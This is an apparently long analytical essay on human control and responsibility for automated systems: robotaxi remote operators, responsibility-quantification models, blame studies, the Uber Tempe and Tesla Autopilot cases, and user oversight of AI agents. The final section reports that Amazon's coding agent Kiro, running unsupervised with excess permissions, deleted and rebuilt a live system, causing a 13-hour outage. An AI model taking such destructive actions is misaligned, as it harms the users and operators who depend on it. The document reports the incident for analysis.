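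About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. The full delay is longer, because a person also has to take in the scene and decide what to do.

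Remote staff therefore have little control over a sudden hazard, and the companies say their vehicles don't depend on these staff for safety. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that if nobody answers a request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This fallback makes the truck more controllable without giving any person control, and it works only if the truck detects that it has a problem.

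Advice from remote workers can also create a hazard. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Every company had assured the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman objects to Waymo's distinction between guiding a car and driving it. He argues that someone who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. This seems right, since a wrong answer can determine whether the car stops, even if the worker doesn't operate the brakes.

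Tesla gives its remote staff more direct control by letting them drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). According to an analysis of 36 incident reports, relayed in *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce* on the Romanian site Playtech, a person was driving remotely in five of the collisions. None of the five hurt anyone, and at least four happened at under 15 km/h. Tesla doesn't publish the number of remote interventions, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often they end in a crash.

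### Whether the control would work in an emergency

Most usage data come from days when nothing went badly wrong. If an overdose begins on one night in 1,000 at the waterworks, about two years out of three will pass without one. In such a year, the utility's full record of the operator's approvals would show how often she used her controls, but not whether she could have stopped an overdose.

A fall in interventions is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff intervened in Claude Code 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have become less attentive, or they may have had fewer mistakes to correct.

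Real emergencies provide better evidence, though there are few of them. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stood unresponsive while police dealt with a shooting in Austin. An officer scanned a code on the car to contact the company and got into the driver's seat about 30 seconds later. He then needed nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to disengage the software and drive the car into a garage. Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes. That was fast enough to move a stationary car but would be far too slow to stop one heading for a crowd.

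Companies can measure this kind of control before an emergency. Anthropic's false permission prompt worked much like a drill at the waterworks. A taxi company could run a similar test by mixing a recorded scene of a stopped school bus into its remote staff's ordinary requests and counting how many staff members tell the car to wait.

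## Measuring shares of responsibility and judgments of blame

Suppose a remote worker wrongly tells a driverless taxi that it may pass a stopped school bus, and the taxi follows the advice. Both contribute to the outcome, but remote workers' error rate doesn't show how much this worker contributed. Some researchers have proposed formulas for a person's share of causal responsibility. Others have asked members of the public whom they would blame, and their answers don't always match how much each party contributed to the outcome.

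### The operator's share of the uncertainty

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of a system's behaviour comes from the person rather than the automation. They use *entropy*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. If an event has two possible outcomes and one of them has probability p, the entropy is:

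H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Let Y be the automation's output and X the choice the person then makes, which settles the outcome. The person's share is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, divided by the total uncertainty about X:

share = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about the output and the choice together. The person's share of responsibility is 0 if her choice can always be predicted from the automation's output, and 1 if the output doesn't help predict it.

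At the waterworks, suppose the agent recommends either raising the dose or holding it steady, each half the time. The operator follows 95% of both kinds of recommendation and does the opposite in the other 5%. The final decisions are still evenly split, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is:

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

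Her share is therefore about 0.29, even though she changes only one decision in 20. The table gives the share for other operators.

| How often she follows the agent | Her share |
|---|---|
| Always | 0 |
| 99.9% of the time | 0.01 |
| 95% of the time | 0.29 |
| 80% of the time | 0.72 |
| Half the time, by tossing a coin | 1 |
| Never; she always does the opposite | 0 |

### High scores without judgment, low scores with control

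The operator who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score. Her decisions don't depend on the agent's advice, so the formula attributes all the uncertainty to her. This is defensible as a statement about causes, because her coin does set the dose. But Douer and Meyer also offer the score as a measure of how meaningful a person's involvement is, and a coin toss isn't meaningful control of a water supply. The operator who always does the opposite of what the agent recommends scores 0, even though she overturns every recommendation, because the agent's output predicts her choice perfectly.

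Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful control requires a person to have some causal responsibility. On that view, a share of responsibility near 0 is a warning that the person may lack meaningful control, though a high share is only weak evidence that they have it. A share near 0 can also be a false alarm. Suppose the agent gives bad advice once in 1,000 times, and the operator catches every case and otherwise follows the advice. Her controllability score, c, is 1 for this hazard, but her share is only 0.01 because it averages over all her decisions, and in 99.9% of them she follows good advice.

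The score also depends on how the analyst describes the outputs, even when the user's behavior stays the same. For example, a user of Claude Code might approve the usual 97% of permission prompts and refuse the rest at random. If the analyst records only that the agent asked for permission, every output is the same and gives no information about the user's answer, so the user's share is 1. If the analyst records which of 1,000 equally likely commands the agent proposed, and which command then ran, the user's share is about 0.02.

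The model has other limits. It assumes that the person and the automation are stable over time, so it doesn't suit an operator who is still learning or gradually losing her skills. It also doesn't account for how long decisions take. Douer and Meyer show that a weapon that needs an operator's approval to fire can get the same score as one that fires unless the operator aborts the attack, and they conclude that the difference between the two designs is sometimes smaller than people think. That conclusion holds only if the operator always has time to respond, because if she falls asleep, the weapon that doesn't need her approval can still fire.

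In their weapon example, a rational operator's share of responsibility falls below 20% when the automation is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects. Even if an organisation gave her the final decision on every attack, she would contribute little, because it would usually make sense for her to follow the machine. Her share rises if she and the designers value the outcomes very differently. For instance, if she is much more worried than they are about hitting civilians, she has a reason to rely less on the machine, even though it recognises targets better than she does.

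### Responsibility when several safeguards fail

An accident investigator needs a score for one event rather than an average over many. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as:

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's voters scores 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

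Applied to the waterworks, the formula gives different results depending on how the safeguards work together.

| What happened | k | Degree for each |
|---|---|---|
| The limiter, the alarm and the operator all failed, and any one of them could have stopped the overdose | 0 | 1 |
| Someone had to stop the pump and someone else had to close the outlet, and neither did | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three pumps each delivered a dangerous dose, and any one of them was enough to cause the harm | 2 | 1/3 |

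In the first row, the failures of the limiter and the alarm don't lower the operator's score, because nobody would have been harmed if she had acted. The same reasoning applies to the other two safeguards. The three scores add up to 3, so a court couldn't use them as shares to divide the damages. A utility that adds a fourth safeguard of this kind makes the accident less likely, but doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility if all four fail.

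Douer and Meyer object that this type of score is deterministic and applies to a known set of past actions, while a designer needs an average over future events. Chockler and Halpern do suggest that designers can use the score to assess fault tolerance, because a system tolerates faults well if no component has a high degree of responsibility for keeping it working. A component with a degree of 1/3 belongs to a system that can survive two simultaneous failures.

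They define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what she knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullets and each is equally likely to have them, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

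The definition applies to the operator who left the pump running during the sensor's rinse. If she thought there was a 2% chance that the chlorine reading was false, and stopping the pump would have prevented the harm in that case, her degree of blame is 0.02. If the utility had told her that the sensor rinses at that hour, she should have known better, and her degree of blame would be close to 1. Chockler and Halpern note that lawyers argue about what a person should have known, as when a doctor didn't know about a drug's side effects but could have read about them. Their definition leaves out intentions and the other options a person had, so it covers only part of what people mean by moral blame.

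The formula matches people's intuitions fairly well in at least one setting. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado had groups play a triangle-counting game, and a version of Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how people assigned responsibility within the group better than two simpler models did. But all the players were human and nobody was hurt, so the result may not extend to harm involving autonomous systems.

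### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested their own measure on 60 students in a simulated factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so the students could not be sure from length alone which items were defective. A decision aid showed red for a probable defect and green for an intact item.

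Half the students had an easier version of the task and half had a harder one. An ideal participant working alone would have been right about 87% of the time on the easier version and 69% on the harder one. Every student worked through 100 items with a system that was right 87% of the time and 100 with one that was right 69% of the time. Douer and Meyer compared the share of responsibility they measured from the students' choices with the share a perfectly rational person would have had.

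| Student's version of the task | System's accuracy | Calculated share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder (69%) | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| Harder (69%) | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| Easier (87%) | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| Easier (87%) | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The large gap is in the second row, where the system was much better than the students, who should have followed it nearly always. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the system too often, so they told good items from bad less well than it did alone. They would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles. Their larger share of the outcome made the outcome worse, which is a problem for attempts to make automation safer by giving people more influence over it.

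In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two good systems. One was set to weigh mistakes as the students were meant to, while the other was set so cautiously that it also showed red for 65% of the intact items. The students' calculated share of responsibility was 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and their measured shares were 43% and 85%. They were right to rely less on the overcautious system, but again relied too little on the other one.

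Across the six averages from both experiments, the calculated and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. Douer and Meyer take this as evidence that the model can predict behaviour. The correlation shows that the model ranks the shares correctly, but its estimate for an operator using a much better system could be wrong by more than 30 percentage points.

The students' error was also the opposite of the one on the test track, where drivers trusted a car too much. The students learned whether they were right after every item and often saw even the better system make mistakes, whereas the drivers had watched a car perform well for half an hour. People may therefore overrule a system they often see fail and defer to one they have never seen fail, so a share of responsibility measured in one setting may not apply in the other.

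Students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings rose and fell with the measured shares, but they depended more on how good the system seemed than on what the student had contributed. With the better system, students with the harder task rated their contribution at 2.5 on average. When asked whether another person using that system would remain responsible for the work, they gave an average of 4.3. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of answers and found the same pattern in both, but rescaling removes the difference in level. That difference may not mean much, because the questions were worded differently. It could also mean that people still call someone responsible when they no longer think she contributes much.

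### Whom people blame when a driver and a car both err

Researchers often study blame by asking participants to judge *vignettes*, short descriptions of invented events. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) uses vignettes in which a car kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can override any mistake. Each driver can be a human or a machine.

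In one type of crash, the main driver fails to swerve and the monitor fails to intervene, so both make a mistake. The researchers asked 786 people in the US to rate each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100. The two ratings were similar, so the averages below combine them.

| Main driver | Monitor | Rating of the main driver | Rating of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
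| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

When a human and a machine shared the car, participants rated the human 16 to 24 points higher, whichever of them was driving. A second study of 779 people, some of whom rated the manufacturer instead of the car, found gaps of 11 to 24 points. Participants didn't think the machine was less competent, so perceived competence can't explain its lower ratings.

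The bias disappeared when only one driver made a mistake. In the other type of crash, the main driver was staying safely in lane when the monitor swerved into a pedestrian. Participants gave the monitor 84 if it was a machine and 87 if it was a human, and gave the main driver about 20 or less in both cases. They were willing to blame a machine when no human had also made a mistake.

In a third study, with 973 people, the car had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The researchers found no reliable difference between humans and machines. The result for shared mistakes may therefore not apply to cases where people disagree about the right action.

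The human drivers in these vignettes could have saved the pedestrian, so blaming them isn't obviously unfair. The studies show that people judge humans and machines differently for similar mistakes. Whether people also blame a driver who had little chance of preventing a crash is a separate question.

### Blame for drivers who were slow to take over

For *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Niek Beckers and colleagues recruited 250 people with driving licences and analysed the answers of 238. Each participant read one of five versions of the same story. A partially automated car has driven well for a long time when it encounters a situation it can't handle and signals the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. She fails to do so, and the car crashes.

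In one version, Robyn has been watching the road. In the others, she has been distracted, briefly or for longer, either because she chose to use the entertainment system or because her mind wandered. Participants rated how aware she was, how able she was to take control, and how responsible she, the car and the manufacturer were for the crash.

Participants recognised that a distracted driver is less able to act, but they held her more responsible than an attentive one. In the statistical model, the car was rated about 65 points below the driver on a 100-point responsibility scale, and the manufacturer about 56 points below her. It made no detectable difference whether she had chosen to read the news or had drifted into thinking about dinner.

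Robyn's perceived ability had almost no effect on her responsibility rating. For each point of ability she lost, her estimated responsibility fell by only 0.07 points, and the true effect could be zero or as high as 0.23. At 0.23, a driver who seemed 40 points less able would be rated about nine points less responsible. The results are therefore compatible with a small effect, but not with anything close to the balance between ability and responsibility that Beckers and colleagues consider reasonable.

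Some participants explained, plausibly, that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have known from the manual that she had to supervise it. This is the same reasoning as tracing blame back to the decision to deploy a system. It is fairly convincing for a driver who decides to read the news, but less so for one whose mind wanders, since people can't stay alert for hours just by deciding to. It also doesn't explain why participants assigned so little responsibility to the manufacturer, which had chosen a design that depends on constant attention.

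Participants may not have known how hard this kind of supervision is. The story didn't mention the research on it, and most participants had rarely or never driven such a car. The story was also vague about how much time the driver had, so participants had to guess whether an alert driver could have avoided the crash. The title describes these crashes as ones that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid", but the researchers concluded this from other studies, and the participants didn't read it.

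### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone* applies this idea to the person nearest to the machine, who takes the blame when something goes wrong. As Douer and Meyer describe it, designers keep people in the loop to deal with unexpected events that they may be unable to handle, and these people then bear the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails.

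The *liability sink* that Ryan and colleagues feared their diabetes tool would make of the doctor is much the same idea.

Both ideas imply that the operator gets most of the blame and that she had little control. They also suggest that blame moves to her from someone else. The vignettes support these claims to different degrees.

The first claim has good support. Participants put most of the responsibility on Robyn, and they rated the human higher than the machine when both made mistakes. But they didn't automatically blame the nearest human. When the machine alone swerved into a pedestrian, the human driver got a rating of only 19. Participants seem to put the blame on a person only when they can see at least some failing on her part.

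The only evidence about lack of control comes from Robyn's case, and it is indirect. Participants thought she was less able to act and still held her responsible, but none of them were told that she had no chance to act.

The evidence for a transfer of blame is weakest. When Awad and colleagues replaced one of two machines with a human, the remaining machine's blame rating fell by 10 to 15 points. If that blame had moved to the human, she should have been rated higher than a human who shared the car with another human. The ratings were about the same, at 78 against 74 for a main driver and 73 against 74 for a monitor. The human protected the machine, as a crumple zone would, but she didn't absorb the blame it lost.

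That may matter more to the manufacturer than to the driver. Beckers and colleagues likewise found that blame did not shift between the driver, the car and the manufacturer as the driver became less able to act.

A more direct test would hold the accident constant and vary only the operator's control. Participants could read about the operators of the north and south plants, who see the same alarm and respond at the same speed. One has days to stop the overdose, while the other is five minutes too late. If participants blamed the two equally, even after reading exactly how much time each had, the evidence for a moral crumple zone would be much stronger. A version without an operator would show whether participants then blame the utility and the integrator more.

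The test would also extend the evidence beyond cars. Awad and colleagues expect similar patterns for doctors, judges and soldiers who work with machines, but they didn't study them. Users of AI agents differ from drivers in ways that could change the result. An agent's user often sets its permissions, which might make her seem more to blame, but she may never see the action that causes the harm.

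### From survey answers to verdicts

Awad and colleagues predict that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers when a driver and a car both make mistakes, and suggest that national safety rules may be needed to correct for this. They point to a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, after which the press spread an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a film. Press coverage of a single crash is weak evidence of how juries will decide.

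A vignette leaves out most of what happens in court. Participants read a few sentences and accept them as true, while the two sides in a trial may disagree about what the car detected and when it warned the driver. Jurors also hear witnesses, receive instructions on the law and must discuss the case together. Under strict liability, blame may not be at issue.

Another problem with the rating scales is that participants can give both the driver and the car 80 out of 100, whereas jurors who divide fault have to make the shares add up to 100%. Both studies also included ratings of the car itself, which can't pay damages. And people seem to assign some blame whatever happened, so a rating of 30 may mean very little. In Awad and colleagues' second study, the occupant of a fully autonomous car that failed to swerve got 33 points without having made any decision, and the industry got 36 when a human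 crashed an ordinary car.

Beckers and colleagues also leave open whether participants would blame Robyn less if they knew how badly people supervise automation. In a trial, her lawyer could call an expert to explain this limitation, and the carmaker's lawyer could read out the warning in the manual. Researchers could give mock juries both kinds of evidence, let them deliberate and ask them to divide the fault between Robyn and the carmaker.

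## Accidents and incidents: who had control and who answered for the harm

Mock juries could show how people divide fault after hearing evidence from both sides, but this section covers real cases in which somebody died or a service went down. The same four questions apply to each case: who held which control, which control failed, who answered for the harm, and whether responsibility went to those who had control.

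### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 72 km/h. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at about 63 km/h and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the impact.

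The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own sensors and driving software. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it did, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It also couldn't predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators told investigators they encountered them routinely.

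The software recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. After that second, it would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could prevent the collision altogether, and by then it was too late. A rough calculation suggests how much this design mattered. Uber limited the software's braking to 0.71 g, and 1.2 seconds of braking at that rate reduces a car's speed by:

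0.71 × 9.8 m/s² × 1.2 s ≈ 8.4 m/s ≈ 30 km/h

Immediate braking might therefore have roughly halved the impact speed. The brakes would have needed a moment to reach full force, but the slowing car would also have taken longer to reach Herzberg.

### What the operator could have done

Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On an earlier pass of the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Just before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds, then looked up one second before impact. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

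In every account, she was looking away from the road. Her lawyers said she was reading a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday (2023). She had told the investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no activity at that time.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure is measured from when the car came out of a curve, since drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lanes. Two seconds would leave little margin, because Zhang and colleagues' model of takeover times implies an average of about 2.0 seconds for a driver who is already supervising and hears no warning (1.62 × 2.66 ÷ 2.15). An attentive operator who first saw Herzberg after the curve might not have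 stopped in time, but would probably have hit her at a much lower speed. This is consistent with the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

It doesn't seem to have been too dark to see Herzberg. Four nights later, a police officer driving slowly towards the site could see a colleague with a bicycle from about 194 metres away. The officer was looking for someone, which makes that distance generous, but the investigators also found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough.

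*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but Vasquez had to respond instantly only because she had been looking down. It is harder to say whether a person can keep watching a car that nearly always drives well. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB regards prolonged distraction like hers as a typical effect of automation complacency and says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

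That is a good reason to blame her less, but it doesn't excuse her entirely. She chose to play a television show, and Uber's rules banned phone use at the wheel. Complacency may explain why this seemed safe to her.

### What Uber and the authorities could have done

That night, Uber had several ways to protect pedestrians that didn't depend on Vasquez's attention. The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

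Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash with a real car and a moving dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. The two systems then ran together, so engineers could solve the incompatibility.

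The lost protection was large. Suppose an operator fails to react to one such pedestrian in ten. If automatic braking prevents 17 out of 20 of the resulting collisions, the rate falls from 10 to 1.5 collisions per 100 pedestrians. The 17 out of 20 comes from variations on a single crash, so it is weak evidence about other roads and pedestrians, but radar keeps working when the operator is distracted.

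In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Before then, one operator had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. The remaining operator had to do both jobs, looking away from the road now and then to use a tablet, and had no colleague beside her to notice if she used a phone.

A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. Uber had no safety department. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

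Public authorities had some control too. Arizona did not review companies' plans for tests with a person in the car, and the federal regulator only asked developers for voluntary safety reports. The city of Tempe also had a small part, because the strip between the carriageways had decorative bricks that looked like a footpath, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. Investigators couldn't establish how Herzberg had reached the strip, so it isn't clear whether the bricks influenced her.

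### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Methamphetamine had probably affected Herzberg's judgment.

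The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars its accident reports from evidence in civil claims for damages. Its ranking of causes still influences how people describe the crash. Newsday, for example, reported that the agency had found Vasquez's inattention to be the "main cause". The causal tests described earlier give no basis for such a ranking. Her inattention and the disabled braking were probably both necessary for the crash, since either an alert operator or Volvo's system would probably have prevented it or made it less severe.

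Ryan and colleagues compared the findings with the duties and the legal outcomes. They judged that every factor in this table contributed to the crash.

| Finding | Whose role | Legal duty identified | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator was inattentive | Vasquez | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Little monitoring of operators' attention | Uber | None | Not tested |
| Limited risk analysis | Uber | None known | Not tested |
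| Automatic braking switched off | Uber | None known | Not tested |
| Poor safety culture | Uber | None known | Not tested |
| Pedestrian crossed illegally | Herzberg | Yes | None |
| Lack of state and federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Not available | None |

The third column seems to refer to specific legal rules. Uber might still have owed Herzberg an ordinary duty of care under the law of negligence, and a civil trial would have examined whether it did. Uber settled her family's claim before trial without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity to test important questions about AI and civil liability. That is a loss for the public, but settling may well have been best for the family, who avoided years of litigation.

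The criminal case against Uber ended even sooner. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons in her one-page letter, but she recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The case then went back to the first office, which could now pursue Vasquez alone.

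Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. But Uber had also given her the job of recording events on the tablet. She wasn't doing that at the time of the crash, so it doesn't clear her, but it is relevant to how well Uber had designed the role.

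Vasquez's responsibility therefore roughly matched her control. She could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and she neglected a duty she understood. This makes Tempe an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. Uber's responsibility did not match its control. It had more kinds of control than Vasquez and had them for months, but no court has ruled on what it owed Herzberg.

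Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture. They are more hesitant to hold it responsible for its weak risk analysis, which they think may not have been fully voluntary, because people feared for the organisation's survival and staff felt unable to raise concerns. This might excuse an engineer who was afraid of losing her job, but it excuses the company much less, since its managers decided how to respond to the pressure and whether staff could speak up.

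Uber suffered other consequences after the accident. It stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. It closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. That December, it resumed testing in Pittsburgh on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away. These changes gave people more control over the car and cost Uber a great deal. But a company can lose business after an accident whether or not it was at fault, so the losses don't show how much of the responsibility was Uber's.

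### The verdict against Tesla

A Miami jury had to decide how much responsibility Tesla bore for a crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

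In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and left the larger share to the driver (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

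McGee had the most direct control, since he could have left the phone where it was or stopped the car before looking for it. Tesla couldn't prevent him from bending down, but it had decided how the car would check his attention and respond if he stopped watching, and how to describe the system to buyers. The jury considered claims that the design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, according to Midpage (2025), a case-summary site. The judge had already ruled for Tesla on claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

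Tesla could have foreseen that drivers would stop paying attention. A driver had died in Florida in 2016 with Autopilot on. After investigating, the NTSB asked six manufacturers of similar systems in 2017 to improve how they detect and alert inattentive drivers. This was about two years before McGee's crash. The agency later listed Autopilot among several product names that can confuse the public about how much a car can do by itself. Both points make it harder to argue that McGee's distraction was a surprise, though neither proves that his car was defective.

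In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court. The victims argue that McGee was misled about the safety of Autopilot and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, September 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness rather than any defect, and in November it was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

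Recklessness and a defect could both have contributed, although Tesla argues as if only one could have. McGee may have been reckless in taking his eyes off the road, and a better design might still have slowed the car when he did. The jury's split reflects this possibility.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is unconvincing as an argument about blame, because a company can be responsible for a third of the harm and still have behaved very badly. WLF also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. This objection is more serious, and it depends on what Tesla knew and why it chose its design, which can't be inferred from Tesla's 33% share of responsibility.

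Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A cap based on the $42.6 million that Tesla owes in compensation would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million.

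The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups object that the verdict expands product liability by imposing a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in cars. Their worry is reasonable up to a point, since almost any crash looks preventable once somebody imagines an extra feature. But a feature that steers for the driver makes it easier for him to stop watching the road. It seems fair to expect the company that introduces this hazard to guard against it, even if ordinary cars don't need the same safeguard.

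The jurors put most of the fault on the driver, as survey participants did in the story about Robyn. But they also punished the manufacturer heavily, which doesn't look like the leniency towards carmakers that Awad and colleagues predicted. The verdict is a weak test of the survey results, since it comes from one jury and an appeals court may still change it.

The formal outcomes of the Tempe and Tesla cases are almost the reverse of what control would suggest. Uber had hired and trained Vasquez, filmed her at work and could have put a colleague beside her, whereas Tesla had sold McGee a car. If a third of the responsibility is a fair share for Tesla, Uber's share of the Tempe crash could easily be as large. A jury assessed Tesla's share because that case went to trial, while Uber settled. Arizona jurors might have judged Uber's share differently, and would have applied their own state's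 law.

Drivers have also faced criminal charges over crashes in which the company's part was open to question. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. Newsday describes this as probably the first felony case against someone using a partly automated system.

### Amazon's coding agent and the misconfigured role

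A service at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, went down in December 2025. Nobody was hurt, and the company and its critics still disagree about the cause. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, fix a problem without supervision. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to delete the system and rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours.

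Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected one tool, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon says that no customer contacted it about the problem and that the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. In other statements quoted by The Decoder, the company called the involvement of AI "a coincidence" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

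The newspaper's account and Amazon's are largely compatible. If the newspaper's account is accurate, several things had to go wrong together, and different people could have changed each of them.

| Condition | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| A role gave too much access to the live system | Whoever configured or checked the role |
| The agent could use that access without asking anyone | The engineer, and the managers who set the rules for agents |
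| The agent chose to delete and rebuild the system | The team that developed Kiro |
| Nobody else reviewed the change | The managers who decided when to require a review |

Amazon attributes the incident to the first condition, which was probably a real cause, since an agent can't delete a system it has no permission to touch. But the same reasoning applies to the other three conditions. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that an AI agent made this one.

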